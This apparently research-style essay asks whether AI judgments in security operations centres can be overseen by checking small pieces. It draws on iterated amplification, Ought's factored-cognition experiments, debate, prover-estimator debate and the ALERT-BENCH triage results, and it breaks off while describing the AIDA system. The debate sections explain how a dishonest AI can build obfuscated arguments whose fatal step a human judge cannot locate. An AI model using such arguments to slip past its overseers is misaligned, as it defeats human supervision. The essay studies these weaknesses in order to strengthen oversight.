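# Can defensive cybersecurity judgment be supervised by splitting it into human-checkable pieces?

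## How network defence works and what it would mean to supervise it in pieces

Network defence is the work of noticing intruders in an organisation's computer systems and getting them out. In larger organisations, a team called the security operations centre (SOC) usually does this work. The team spends much of its day on alerts, which detection tools issue when activity matches a suspicious pattern. AI systems now investigate some of these alerts faster than people can read the results.

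One proposal for overseeing AI in network defence is to split its work into pieces, an idea from research on overseeing AI whose work is too large for a person to judge whole. A piece is a part of a defensive judgment small enough for one person to check from the material supplied with it, and supervision in pieces means using those checks to oversee or train the AI. The alternative is a whole-case check, in which a reviewer sees all the evidence and decisions of one investigation together. Whether checking pieces can replace whole-case checks depends a good deal on what defenders do day to day.

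### From alert to response

Hubbard, who writes for the security training organisation SANS Institute, divides SOC work into five activities: collecting data, detecting threats in it, triaging the alerts, investigating the ones that matter and responding to real threats. The data is telemetry, the records that computers, networks and applications keep of what happened on them, such as logins, downloads and changed settings. Most of these records end up in a SIEM (security information and event management system), which the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) defines as software that collects, centralises and analyses log data for security purposes. In practice it is a large searchable store of logs. According to the NCSC, Britain's national cyber security agency, the SIEM correlates the logs, checks them against rules and produces alerts for someone to triage.

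Triage is the first decision on an alert: whether to close it or escalate it for investigation. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which first-tier analysts make that decision. They tend to be the team's junior members. Second-tier analysts investigate the escalated alerts, checking what the account or machine did before and after and whether anything else shows the same signs. The third tier handles forensics and threat hunting, which means searching telemetry for intruders that no alert has flagged. If a first-tier analyst closes a real attack alert as harmless (a wrong closure), the second tier never sees the attack unless another alert or a hunter detects it.

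Once an investigation confirms an attack, someone has to respond, for example by disabling an account, cutting a machine off from the network or restoring what the intruder damaged. Some SOCs automate part of this with a second kind of platform, known as SOAR, which can carry out responses as well as analyse logs. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) describes some organisations whose SOC does the rest itself, others that bring in outside staff when an incident starts, and others with a separate response team. So a single case may change hands several times. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied the records of a nine-person SOC at an American supercomputing centre and found that 65% of successful attacks there took more than one analyst to investigate. The SOC detected about two thirds of the attacks on the day they happened,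 but investigations took 53 days on average.

Hunters and red teams work outside this line. When Crowley asked SOC staff what triggers a response, 86% named alerts from individual computers, 78% automated SIEM alerts and 63% evidence from hunting, so hunting is common but most work still begins with an alert. A red team is a group of specialists hired to attack the organisation as a real intruder would and report how its defence performed. About 94% of the surveyed SOCs have some red-team activity, including outsourced work. Red teams matter for supervision because they know exactly what they did, so they can supply the right answers that everyday alerts lack.

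Defenders commonly describe an intruder's behaviour using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of tactics and techniques. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the attacker's reason for an action, such as getting hold of passwords, and a technique as the way of achieving it. As of October, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics and 227 techniques in the catalogue for business networks. The tactics have no fixed order, and an intruder may skip some of them.

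### Why nearly every alarm is false

The base rate is the share of alerts or events that belong to real attacks, and it is very low. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, one of which comes from a real attack. A detector screens them all. It catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless activity, which sounds excellent. On an average day it produces:

- false alarms: 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100
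- true alarms: 1 × 0.99 ≈ 1
- share of alarms that are real: 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 99.99) ≈ 1%

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument with a medical test that has the same error rates, then applied it to a small computer network. Axelsson assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions touching ten records each, which gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at the same false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms would fall only to 58%. That share therefore depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate.

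Axelsson's inputs were informed guesses, whereas Yang and colleagues had measurements from one research centre with an unusually open network. The centre recorded 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022, between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. Of these, 0.01% had any connection with a successful attack, the same 1 in 10,000 as in the calculation above. That does not mean several successful attacks a day, because a single attack can set off many alerts. The centre suffered 11 successful attacks in the period, and one of them, in November 2021, set off more than a thousand alerts by itself. Four of the 11 could not be detected from network alerts at all. The centre's alert volume, at least, is far from typical. Kohgadai (2026), in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, gives a median of roughly 100 alerts a day across the organisations in a commercial survey.

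Almost half (49%) of the alerts that came to nothing were what the researchers call benign triggers, where the rule correctly detected the activity it was meant to catch, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. At least another 27% were failed attacks. Calling these alerts "false" is therefore a bit misleading. Often the detection tool has made no mistake, and the analyst needs information about the organisation that is not in the alert.

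The same arithmetic makes the closures hard to supervise. The detector in the example passes over about 9,900 alerts a day and misses the real one about once in 100 days, which is one wrong closure in about 990,000. A supervisor who rechecked 100 random closures a day would take about 27 years on average to find one. Axelsson was not concerned about the alarms that stay silent, because almost all of them should. This is right about the probabilities, but it also means that a long run of correct closures is very weak evidence that the detector would catch an attack.

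### How far AI does the work in late 2026

Volume is the main reason SOCs give for turning to AI. Davison (2026), in *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored*, reports a survey of 250 professionals for Prophet Security, a company that sells AI for SOCs. Respondents said that an investigation takes about 75 minutes on average and that 28% of alerts are never investigated. At that pace, investigating 100 alerts would take 125 hours, or a full working day for about sixteen people. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports that a survey by Dropzone AI, which also sells AI investigators, put the share of alerts never investigated at 55%. Both companies profit from the problem they are measuring, and the gap between 28% and 55% suggests that neither number is firm.

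Estimates of how many SOCs use AI depend heavily on what counts as use. Crowley's survey of 444 practitioners, sponsored by Horizon3.ai and Dataminr among others, had the broadest question and the highest result, with 79% using AI or machine-learning tools of some kind. That 79% includes 36% that have made the tools part of a defined workflow and 43% whose analysts use them without one. In Prophet Security's survey, 40% use AI in their daily work and 56% are evaluating or piloting it. Dropzone AI reports that 39% use AI in full production and the same share use it for autonomous investigations.

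The share is lower again for AI agents, which are systems that plan a series of steps, use tools to carry them out and revise the plan as they go. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports on a survey by the threat-intelligence company Flashpoint in which 25% of security teams actively use agents, 20% run a closed pilot, 35% are considering adoption within two years and 20% have no plans. Taken together, the surveys suggest that between a quarter and two fifths of SOCs regularly use AI for investigation or something close to it. The surveys' sponsors all sell to security teams, so the true share may well be lower.

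Security teams often limit the authority they give AI agents. The agents in Flashpoint's survey mostly retrieve information and rank alerts, and some block addresses or update blocklists, but many teams hesitate to let them make decisions with larger effects. One respondent said, "An agent that's confidently wrong is worse than one that's slow." *Chapter 3*, which reports a 2026 survey by the security vendor Darktrace, found that 74% of respondents said they were limiting what AI may do by itself in their SOC until its outputs become easier to explain. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI alert screening and found that only a small subset had evidence from working SOCs.

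*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal by Oesch and colleagues to give each defensive agent a single stage of the work, or a narrow function within one. They argue that this limits the actions open to the agent, simplifies its training and fits the way SOCs already operate. But a stage is far larger than a piece that a human could check. "Investigate this alert" may take an analyst an hour and involve dozens of small judgments, which a supervisor would have to separate.

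### An invented intrusion in five steps

In a hypothetical company, an intruder has obtained one employee's password. Over one night, the intruder leaves five traces in the telemetry, and each has an innocent explanation that would usually be correct.

| Step | What the records show | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Odd login | An employee in accounts logs in late, from an unfamiliar place | The employee is travelling |
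| 2. New mail rule | The employee's mailbox starts moving certain messages to a folder | The employee is tidying an overfull inbox |
| 3. Service account | An account that belongs to a program, not a person, becomes active at an unusual hour | An overnight job started late |
| 4. New connection | One machine connects to another that it has never contacted before | IT staff are moving files |
| 5. Backup change | The company's backups now expire sooner | Someone is trying to cut storage costs |

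Together, the traces show that someone got in, hid some correspondence, found an account with wider access, moved to a second machine and weakened the company's ability to recover. An analyst who sees only one row has little reason to escalate. If five analysts each reviewed one row, they could all close their rows, and it would be hard to fault any of them on the evidence they had.

The evidence of the intruder is mostly in the relations between the rows. The employee's session led to the use of the service account, the service account opened the connection, and the backup change came from the machine at the other end. A boundary is the line between two pieces, across which evidence or responsibility has to pass. If nobody passes those relations across a boundary, there is a gap, which means an attack can pass every separate check even though a check of the whole case would reveal it.

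### When a judgment splits cleanly

Separate checks can replace a review of the whole only if four conditions hold. These conditions are easy to confuse, but it helps to distinguish them because they fail for different reasons.

*Sufficiency* means that each piece can be judged from its own material. The login record alone does not show whether the employee is travelling, but the record and the travel calendar together might. The benign triggers that Yang and colleagues counted suggest that event data may often be insufficient, since the fact that explains such an alert is typically about the business rather than the event. More context can always be added, but each addition makes the piece bigger, and with all the context included the reviewer would be judging the whole case.

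*Checkability* is the condition that a person can check a piece reliably. A piece may contain all the right facts and still fail this condition if the decisive line sits among several thousand others or takes ten years' experience to recognise. Small error rates also add up. A checker who is right about each row 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets all five rows of the table right in only 77% of cases (0.95 to the fifth power). Crowley worries about AI output so confident and well formatted that nobody on the team has the expertise to challenge it.

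The invented intrusion is mainly a problem of *recombination*, the condition that correct verdicts on the pieces add up to a correct verdict on the whole. The five verdicts, including "this login is consistent with travel", can all be correct without implying that nothing is wrong. Simple rules for combining them fail. Escalating every case with one odd event would overwhelm the SOC, given the base rate. Multiplying probabilities is unreliable because the events are not independent. If each turned up innocently on one day in fifty, independence would imply that all five coincide on about one day in 312 million, but a planned server move could easily produce the last three together, making that figure meaningless. A defender of supervision in pieces can fairly reply that the split should include a further piece for checking whether these events belong together. The best version of the proposal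 probably has many such pieces, but each must also meet the conditions of sufficiency and checkability, and someone has to decide which of the day's thousands of events to compare.

Finally, all of this must hold when an opponent chooses the inputs, a requirement called *robustness*. Ordinary quality control can treat mistakes as accidents, but an intruder can seek them out. Suppose a checker misjudges one login in a thousand, and always the same sort of login. It is 99.9% reliable on everyday traffic but useless against an intruder who has worked out which sort it misjudges, and the average doesn't reveal this weakness. Axelsson gives an older example in a footnote, a piece of lore from the security trade that the time to get past an electronic alarm is during the day, in normal operation, when the staff have grown used to false alarms.

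## What supervision in pieces assumes and how it has fared on other tasks

To train an AI, someone has to be able to tell good work from bad. The idea of supervising an AI in pieces comes from tasks where nobody can do this, which *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls "beyond human scale". One of its examples is managing the security of a large computer network, where no single person can take in enough of what is happening to judge the AI's decisions. The AI might eventually learn from how its decisions turn out, but this would be very slow.

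### One round, step by step

Their method, iterated amplification, gives a person several copies of the AI in training as assistants. With the invented intrusion as the case, one round might go like this:

1. *Split.* The analyst starts with a question too large to answer directly, such as "Does this late login belong to an attack?", and picks a smaller question that would help, such as "Was the employee travelling?"
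2. *Answer.* A copy of the AI answers the smaller question. The analyst reads the answer and picks the next question, perhaps "What did the account do in the following hour?"
3. *Check.* The analyst decides how far to rely on each answer. The 2018 method has no separate step for this, but supervision in pieces depends on it, so each answer would have to come with the records behind it.
4. *Recombine.* The analyst answers the original question in the light of the smaller answers.
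5. *Train.* The AI learns to produce the analyst's final answer from the original question alone.

The improved AI then supplies the assistants for the next round. Beth Barnes, who has worked on these methods, described the process on the podcast AXRP (2021). The first model imitates a person doing small tasks, the next imitates a person who can hand tasks to the first model, and so on, with each model standing in for more layers of helpers. If all goes well, the last model approximates an enormous team.

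A person could hardly take part in every training example, so Christiano and colleagues trained another model to predict how the person splits questions and combines answers. In their experiments, amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of splitting and recombining, depending on the task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples with correct answers. Amplification learned almost as fast as ordinary training but used about twice as much computation per question.

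Christiano and colleagues tested only five toy problems, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. A hand-written program split up the problems in place of a person, and the smallest questions always received correct answers. They say the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

The case for supervision in pieces on real tasks assumes that a person coordinating several copies of the AI can do better than one copy alone. This assumption is fairly modest, because the AI still has something to learn from even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one. The copies can work one after another, and they don't have the office politics that human organisations do. Even with those politics, organisations often outperform individuals, and a SOC already divides up work that is too much for one person. For network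 defence, the weakness is that an AI could improve on average in every round and still miss the same kind of attack in all of them.

Once trained, the AI may also reach its answers without splitting the problem, by a completely different route from the one the analyst used. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage because looking at a problem whole is often more efficient. But it means that even good checks during training do not show a supervisor how the AI reaches a verdict later. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes one remedy, in which the person also inspects the model itself from time to time during training, with the model's help.

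### What happened when people saw one step each

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied whether people can do complex thinking together when each sees very little of the context. It called this work factored cognition. In a progress update, Ought (2018) planned to compare isolated workers with one person who does the whole breakdown, because a person who splits a problem alone remembers the other parts, which can make the parts seem more independent than they are.

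Ought (2020) then tested isolated workers on arguments about film reviews. An expert read a whole review, wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and built an argument for the claim from smaller claims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw a single step of the argument, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed. The analysis covered 49 arguments, 25 of them for false claims.

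Without any evidence, the judges did no better than chance. With the fullest version of the arguments and the best settings for combining judgments, Ought accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, but rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Overall accuracy was 69%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Ought chose those settings after seeing the results, and two other settings it reports gave 59% and 55%. The isolated checks carried some information, but not much, and the result depended heavily on how Ought combined them.

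Under one setting, Ought accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases the judges had not noticed that key evidence was missing. In one example, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world. The smaller claims covered the film's politics and the reviewer's pleasure at its spread, but none connected the two. The reviewer was actually pleased by the film's artistic treatment of history.

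In other cases a quotation misled the judges because it left out context. One reviewer called a group of activists "kids" and "brats", which suggested high-school students, although the rest of the review made clear that they were immature adults. No short quotation could correct that impression, which makes this a failure of sufficiency.

Ought also rejected 12 true claims under this setting, and in half of those cases the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, a reviewer may spend a paragraph showing that a film is good without saying so in any one sentence. In the invented intrusion, too, the evidence as a whole supports a conclusion that no single piece shows.

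The experiment is weak evidence against a well-designed split, because the judges were not specialists, the opposing expert could answer only in quotations, and many of the steps were still too complicated. Ought expected better instructions, rebuttals in the expert's own words and larger trees to help, but had not tried them. Still, the experiment is the closest thing to a direct test with people, and adding more judges per step would probably not have been enough to make it succeed, for arithmetic reasons.

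Radhakrishnan and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on language models in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023). They had a model split questions, answer the parts in separate sessions and combine the answers. They tested whether the reasoning was faithful, meaning that it determined the model's answer, partly by altering the reasoning and seeing if the answer changed. Using separate sessions made the reasoning more faithful than ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but somewhat less accurate. The models of 2023 were far weaker than today's, so the loss of accuracy may not apply to current models. Since then, AI has managed much larger splits in mathematics, where a program can check every part.

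### Fifty checks at 98%

If an investigation has fifty pieces and a checker judges each one correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, the chance that all fifty verdicts are correct is 0.98^50, or about 36%. To raise that chance to 95%, the checker would have to judge each piece correctly about 99.9% of the time.

The effect on the final verdict depends on how the supervisor combines the pieces. Under a rule like Ought's, a case counts as harmless only if all fifty pieces pass. If checkers wrongly fail 2% of harmless pieces, the SOC will escalate 64% of harmless cases, or about 64 a day if it receives 100 harmless alerts daily. But an attack that is obvious in even one piece gets past that piece's checker only 2% of the time. Independent errors therefore waste analysts' time more than they let intruders through. That 2% miss rate doesn't apply to an attack that is visible only in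 the relations between pieces.

Redundancy repairs independent errors well. If three people check each piece and the majority decides, a wrong verdict needs at least two of them to err at once:

- error per piece: 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%
- all fifty pieces correct: 0.9988 to the fiftieth power ≈ 94%

Adding checkers does not remove the errors they share. Suppose half of each checker's errors come from a cause that affects everyone, such as a fact missing from the material. One piece in a hundred then goes wrong however many people check it, so the chance of getting all fifty right is at most 0.99^50, or about 61%.

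Ought's judges seem to have shared errors. At least four people judged each step. Under the setting that let nine false claims through, a step passed only if roughly three quarters of its judges rated it more likely true than not, and every step of all nine arguments passed. Copies of one AI model may share even more errors, since they all come from the same training. Christiano and colleagues use separate copies to answer separate questions, but the copies' mistakes are not necessarily independent. Checkers with different training or different evidence would help more than extra checkers of the same kind, though using different evidence usually means a bigger piece to check.

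### When nobody can find the wrong step

So far the checker's problem has been missing context or ordinary error, but dishonest arguments can be harder to check. This problem appeared in tests of debate, a method related to amplification. Two AIs defend opposite answers and a human judge decides between them, often by looking closely at one disputed step. The hope was that the honest side could always lead the judge to the flaw. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports tests that used people as debaters and physics problems as questions. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument containing a fatal error that nobody can locate, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem.

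Their simplest illustration uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test proves that the number has factors, but finding them is practically impossible. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors below some value X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but neither debater knows which. Splitting the ranges further only produces more claims of the same kind, nearly all of them true.

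The dishonest debater can also use a general method. They pick a plausible supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong, then argue from that claim and repeat the process. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten independent claims are all true is about one in a thousand. The opponent can therefore be almost certain that at least one claim is false without being able to identify which one.

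Barnes and Christiano doubted that the prime-number trick would fool anyone in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of that form. They were more worried about the physics debates, where the honest arguments, too, were long and could fail because of one bad step. They concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough for us to search for flaws or robust enough to survive a few.

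This matters for an AI that closes a case with forty plausible steps. The AI's own reasoning may be short, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version a person could check can be too long for the AI to write out. Barnes and Christiano see a similar gap in human experts, who are often justified in being 90% sure of something they could not prove to a layperson step by step. An experienced analyst's sense that a login "looks wrong" is probably knowledge of this kind.

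Defenders of factoring can point out that the same project solved several other problems. One was the argument that misleads overall even though each of its claims is true, which is similar to the five innocent explanations in the invented intrusion. Barnes and Christiano dealt with it by adding a question about which answer the claims support when taken together. Investigators can also gather new evidence, which debaters over a fixed question cannot do. If there is time, a phone call to the employee may settle what forty steps of inference left uncertain.

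### A debate in which doubt can win

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general reply. In its version of debate, one AI, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Another, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability but does not have to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong, says whether the probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. After the last split, a human judgment settles the disagreement. The prover earns a reward only when it correctly identifies the direction of the estimator's error.

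Suppose one of the prover's ten subclaims is false, and the prover does not know which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 10% chance of being false and still maintain that the whole argument fails. Whichever subclaim the prover picks, the estimate is probably off by only ten percentage points, so the prover has little to gain. The estimator can therefore win even if it cannot find the false subclaim, which the honest side in the earlier debates could not do.

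In return, the honest prover must be able to answer its own subclaims, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number that is lower for more stable arguments.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. A conclusion that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has a ρ of 10, because ten small chances of error can add up. The honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of splitting. With two levels, that is 1/64 for the drug and 1/1,000 for the ten-part argument. The estimator's computation also includes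 a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten, so each split has to have few subclaims.

It is reasonable to require stability when evidence accumulates. An innocent explanation of the invented intrusion is more fragile because all five innocent readings must be true at once, so the protocol can reject it even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, and it is, but almost all alerts are harmless, and a SOC would have to deal with the rejected explanations. However, an honest AI needs only one stable way to make its case. For example, a single approved plan for a server move might explain three of the five traces.

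The theorem's guarantee against a dishonest prover holds on average over a given distribution of questions. In network defence, an intruder chooses which questions the defenders face, so the theorem does not guarantee robustness there. It also assumes that the human judgment at the lowest level is correct. The theorem has needed one repair, after some of the researchers found an error in an earlier version's definition of stability.

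### Why proofs come apart cleanly

Machine-checked proof is the best example of a task that can be split into checkable pieces. The proof is written in a formal language, and a small program called a kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. An untrusted AI can write the proof, because the check does not depend on the writer's honesty or skill.

AI now proves security properties of software on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with its partner Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved such properties for 123 open-source libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Fuzz tests can try only some of the possible inputs, but according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test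 Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 test programs exit normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 MB. The proofs apply to a model of one type of processor running Linux, and they do not rule out other bugs. The work took a few weeks.

Splitting works on a much larger scale in mathematics. Anthropic had Claude produce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with about 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each theorem had only a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be effectively zero. The project could work because the kernel, the program that checks the proof, is exact for practical purposes.

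Exact checking is only part of the reason. A lemma (an intermediate theorem) states everything it depends on. If the kernel has accepted lemma A and a proof that B follows from A, then B is true, whatever anyone learns later. New evidence can, however, undermine a verdict on suspicious activity. "This login is consistent with travel" may be a sound judgment on the login record alone but a poor one once the mail rule is known. Ought describes a similar effect, in which quotations made a claim more than 60% likely on their own but less than 10% likely alongside the full review.

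Proofs also need an exact statement of what to prove, such as "the program does not crash on any input under 64 MB". It is hard to see an equivalent for "this login is harmless", because an employee and a thief with the employee's password can leave identical records.

Even in software, much of the remaining risk lies in the statements being proved and at the boundaries of what the proofs cover. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark for verified programming, and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which CLEVER's creators had accepted. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) warns that a checker can accept a proof of a property so empty that every program has it. According to a post from the Ethereum Foundation, proofs about SP1, a system for proving that programs ran correctly, covered its components separately but assumed that the infrastructure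 connecting them was correct. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer tested a verified compression program and found a memory error in the software running underneath it, which the proof did not cover.

Some pieces of an investigation behave rather like lemmas. A program can check whether an account logged in from a certain address, or whether one machine had ever contacted another before the night under investigation. The answers combine safely if the logs are complete and the intruder has not altered them. Judging those facts to be innocent is a different kind of piece, and analysts begin doing it at triage.

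## Triage: deciding on one alert at a time

If network defence can be split cleanly into pieces that humans can check, it should be possible at triage. Each alert is a single record with one question to answer, and SOCs already assign alerts one by one to their most junior staff. A supervisor could sample the alerts an AI has closed, review each one with the evidence the AI collected, and mark the verdict right or wrong. However, the supervisor may not have sufficient information to judge the verdict, because much of what bears on the answer lies outside the alert.

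### Why a correct rule fires on harmless activity

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. The figure in the title is the estimate of one analyst, who told them, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives." When interviewees explained what they meant by a false positive, most of these alarms turned out to be benign triggers, which are correct detections of legitimate activity.

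One SOC had a customer that sold drop tables, which the analyst took to be folding side tables. "Drop table" is also the database command for deleting a table of data, and attackers sometimes type such commands into web forms in the hope that the site will run them. Every sale therefore set off an alert, and the SOC could not switch the rule off because an attacker might one day use the same words. Technical skill is little help with these alerts if the analyst doesn't know what the customer sells.

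Other interviewees had similar stories. One SOC spent time investigating heavy traffic from its customer to another company, then learned that the customer had recently bought that company. Another team saw a flood of unusual network messages that the networking staff at the next desks could not explain at first. The messages came from a new security tool that the networking staff had installed without telling the SOC. Facts like these may not be in any database. Some customers of outsourced SOCs also classify their network diagrams, so the analysts guarding those networks never see them.

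A supervisor therefore needs the relevant fact about the business as well as the alert and the logs, and somebody has to write that fact down. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) gives examples of SOC reports that justify closing an alert by saying "this poses no issue", or that someone has confirmed the traffic serves business purposes, without explaining those purposes. A person checking such a report can only trust it or redo the investigation.

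Analysts often cannot explain their verdicts, even on their own network. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts at a European SOC six real cases from that SOC and 30 minutes to judge them. The analysts got 60 of 72 verdicts right but correctly explained only 22 of those. All 12 recognised a scheduled security scan, and eight could explain it with the help of the company's list of machines. Eleven rightly closed alerts caused by developers' normal traffic, but only one could say why the traffic was harmless. Two of the six cases were real attacks, and the analysts wrongly closed them in 4 of 24 judgments. The sample is small and comes from one SOC under time pressure, but people missed attacks at triage too.

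### ALERT-BENCH: starting from the alert alone

Some tests of AI triage supply the relevant evidence with the alert, but in ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark that Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built for *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, the AI has to find the evidence itself. They replayed four days of telemetry from a simulated company network into a working SIEM, which produced alerts from both a staged attack and ordinary activity. The AI receives one alert and can search the surrounding records by rule, machine, account, address or time, and look up machines on the network. It then closes or escalates the alert without seeing the correct answer.

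The data is simulated partly because real alerts are hard to share. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026), for example, describes a data set from a real corporation that only the study's researchers may use.

The main test used 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack. Tsegai and colleagues compared five common ways of organising an AI's reasoning, all with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025 that newer models have long overtaken:

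- *Direct-Prompt* makes up to three searches and gives a verdict.
- *ReAct* uses each result to choose the next search, up to five.
- *Self-Consistency* runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict.
- *Self-Refine* investigates, criticises its own verdict and revises it.
- *Chain-of-Verification* (CoVe) writes checking questions about its own verdict, answers them and revises.

The simplest method, Direct-Prompt, did best, but it still missed 91 attack alerts (40.4%) by closing them, the fewest of any method. Its F1 score was 0.744, where a perfect system scores 1. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Recall is the share of attack alerts that the system escalates, and precision is the share of its escalations that belong to attacks. CoVe processed more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt, but it missed 70.2% of the attack alerts and had an F1 score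 of 0.371.

Self-Consistency, which takes the majority of three runs, did not help either. It missed 54.2% of the attack alerts, as one would expect if copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Changing how the model investigated was more useful than repeating the same investigation. The five methods differed enough that, together, they escalated 199 of the 225 attack alerts. A SOC that escalated every alert chosen by any method would therefore have missed only 26 attack alerts (12%), but it would also have sent its analysts 143 harmless ones.

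### When a search finds nothing

Tsegai and colleagues then went through the records of all 6,235 investigations to see how the agents came to close attack alerts. The clearest pattern was that four of the five methods closed at least 88% of attack alerts when their searches found nothing. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts in that situation, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. Further searching often made this mistake more likely. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results.

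An empty search is strong evidence of safety only if the search would probably have found something in a real attack. Suppose that 18% of alerts belong to attacks, as in this sample, and that harmless alerts never have matching records. If the search would find records in 90% of attacks, an empty result lowers the chance of an attack from 18% to about 2%. If it would find records in only 20% of attacks, the chance falls only to about 15%. None of the five methods had a step for judging how good the search was.

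The published counts suggest that empty searches did almost nothing to help the agents tell attacks from false alarms. Across the five methods, the agents closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of those closures (18%) were wrong. Attacks made up the same share of the whole sample, so choosing these alerts at random would have worked about as well. The same practice would look excellent in a real SOC, where attacks are a much smaller share of alerts and most closures would be correct regardless.

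In a working network, a search can also come back empty because the agent chose the wrong hours, a machine never sent its logs or the intruder deleted them. The agent needs to tell these cases apart, and newer models may not do so by default. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested a related problem with general-knowledge questions in *Search Engines Never Say No*. They removed the passages containing the answers from a searchable copy of Wikipedia and had the search tool report that it had found nothing reliable. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, then declined to answer 57% of the time, up from 28% with an ordinary search tool. When the message also included a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown", the figure rose to 81%.

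The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined only 3% of the time. They answered from memory instead, and were right in 39% of cases. A model can reasonably answer trivia from memory, but it has no memory of what happened on a company's network last night. The experiment suggests that a more capable model is not automatically better at stopping when evidence is missing, and that the wording of "nothing found" needs some care. It doesn't show that these models would close attack alerts.

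An assurance that a missing record was satisfactory may be riskier than the missing record alone. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports a test in which agents had to decide whether to act while a relevant record was missing. The requester's claim that someone had already checked the record and found it satisfactory affected the agents' decisions more than the missing record did by itself. A SOC ticket can easily contain such a claim.

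### Reviews that made the verdict worse

Self-Refine and CoVe both include a check, so their results are directly relevant to supervision. Self-Refine's review stage changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 wrong ones and making 79 correct ones wrong. CoVe corrected 25 wrong verdicts and made 132 correct ones wrong.

Both methods had the model review its own decision with its earlier reasoning still in view, and both did worse than no review. Self-Refine mostly changed closures to escalations, which raised its false alarms from 8 to 65. CoVe mostly did the reverse, and the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of its 95 changes, Self-Refine had retrieved no new record, so it was usually reinterpreting the same evidence.

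The agents also searched for evidence about as many times before closing an alert as before escalating it, even though only an escalated alert is sure to get another look. For four of the five methods, fewer searches returned records before a closure than before an escalation. CoVe, for instance, averaged 1.68 such searches before closing an alert and 2.55 before escalating one.

### AIDA: a committed verdict, a challenger and a judge

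Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA around these failures. It divides the work among three AI agents and one ordinary program, which share a ledger of the investigation. They can add entries to the ledger but cannot alter old ones. The system handles an alert as follows:

1. *Search.* An agent called the Strategist decides what evidence it needs. The ordinary program, the Executor, runs up to five searches and enters each result in the ledger. It distinguishes a search that found records from one that ran and found nothing, and from one that failed to run.
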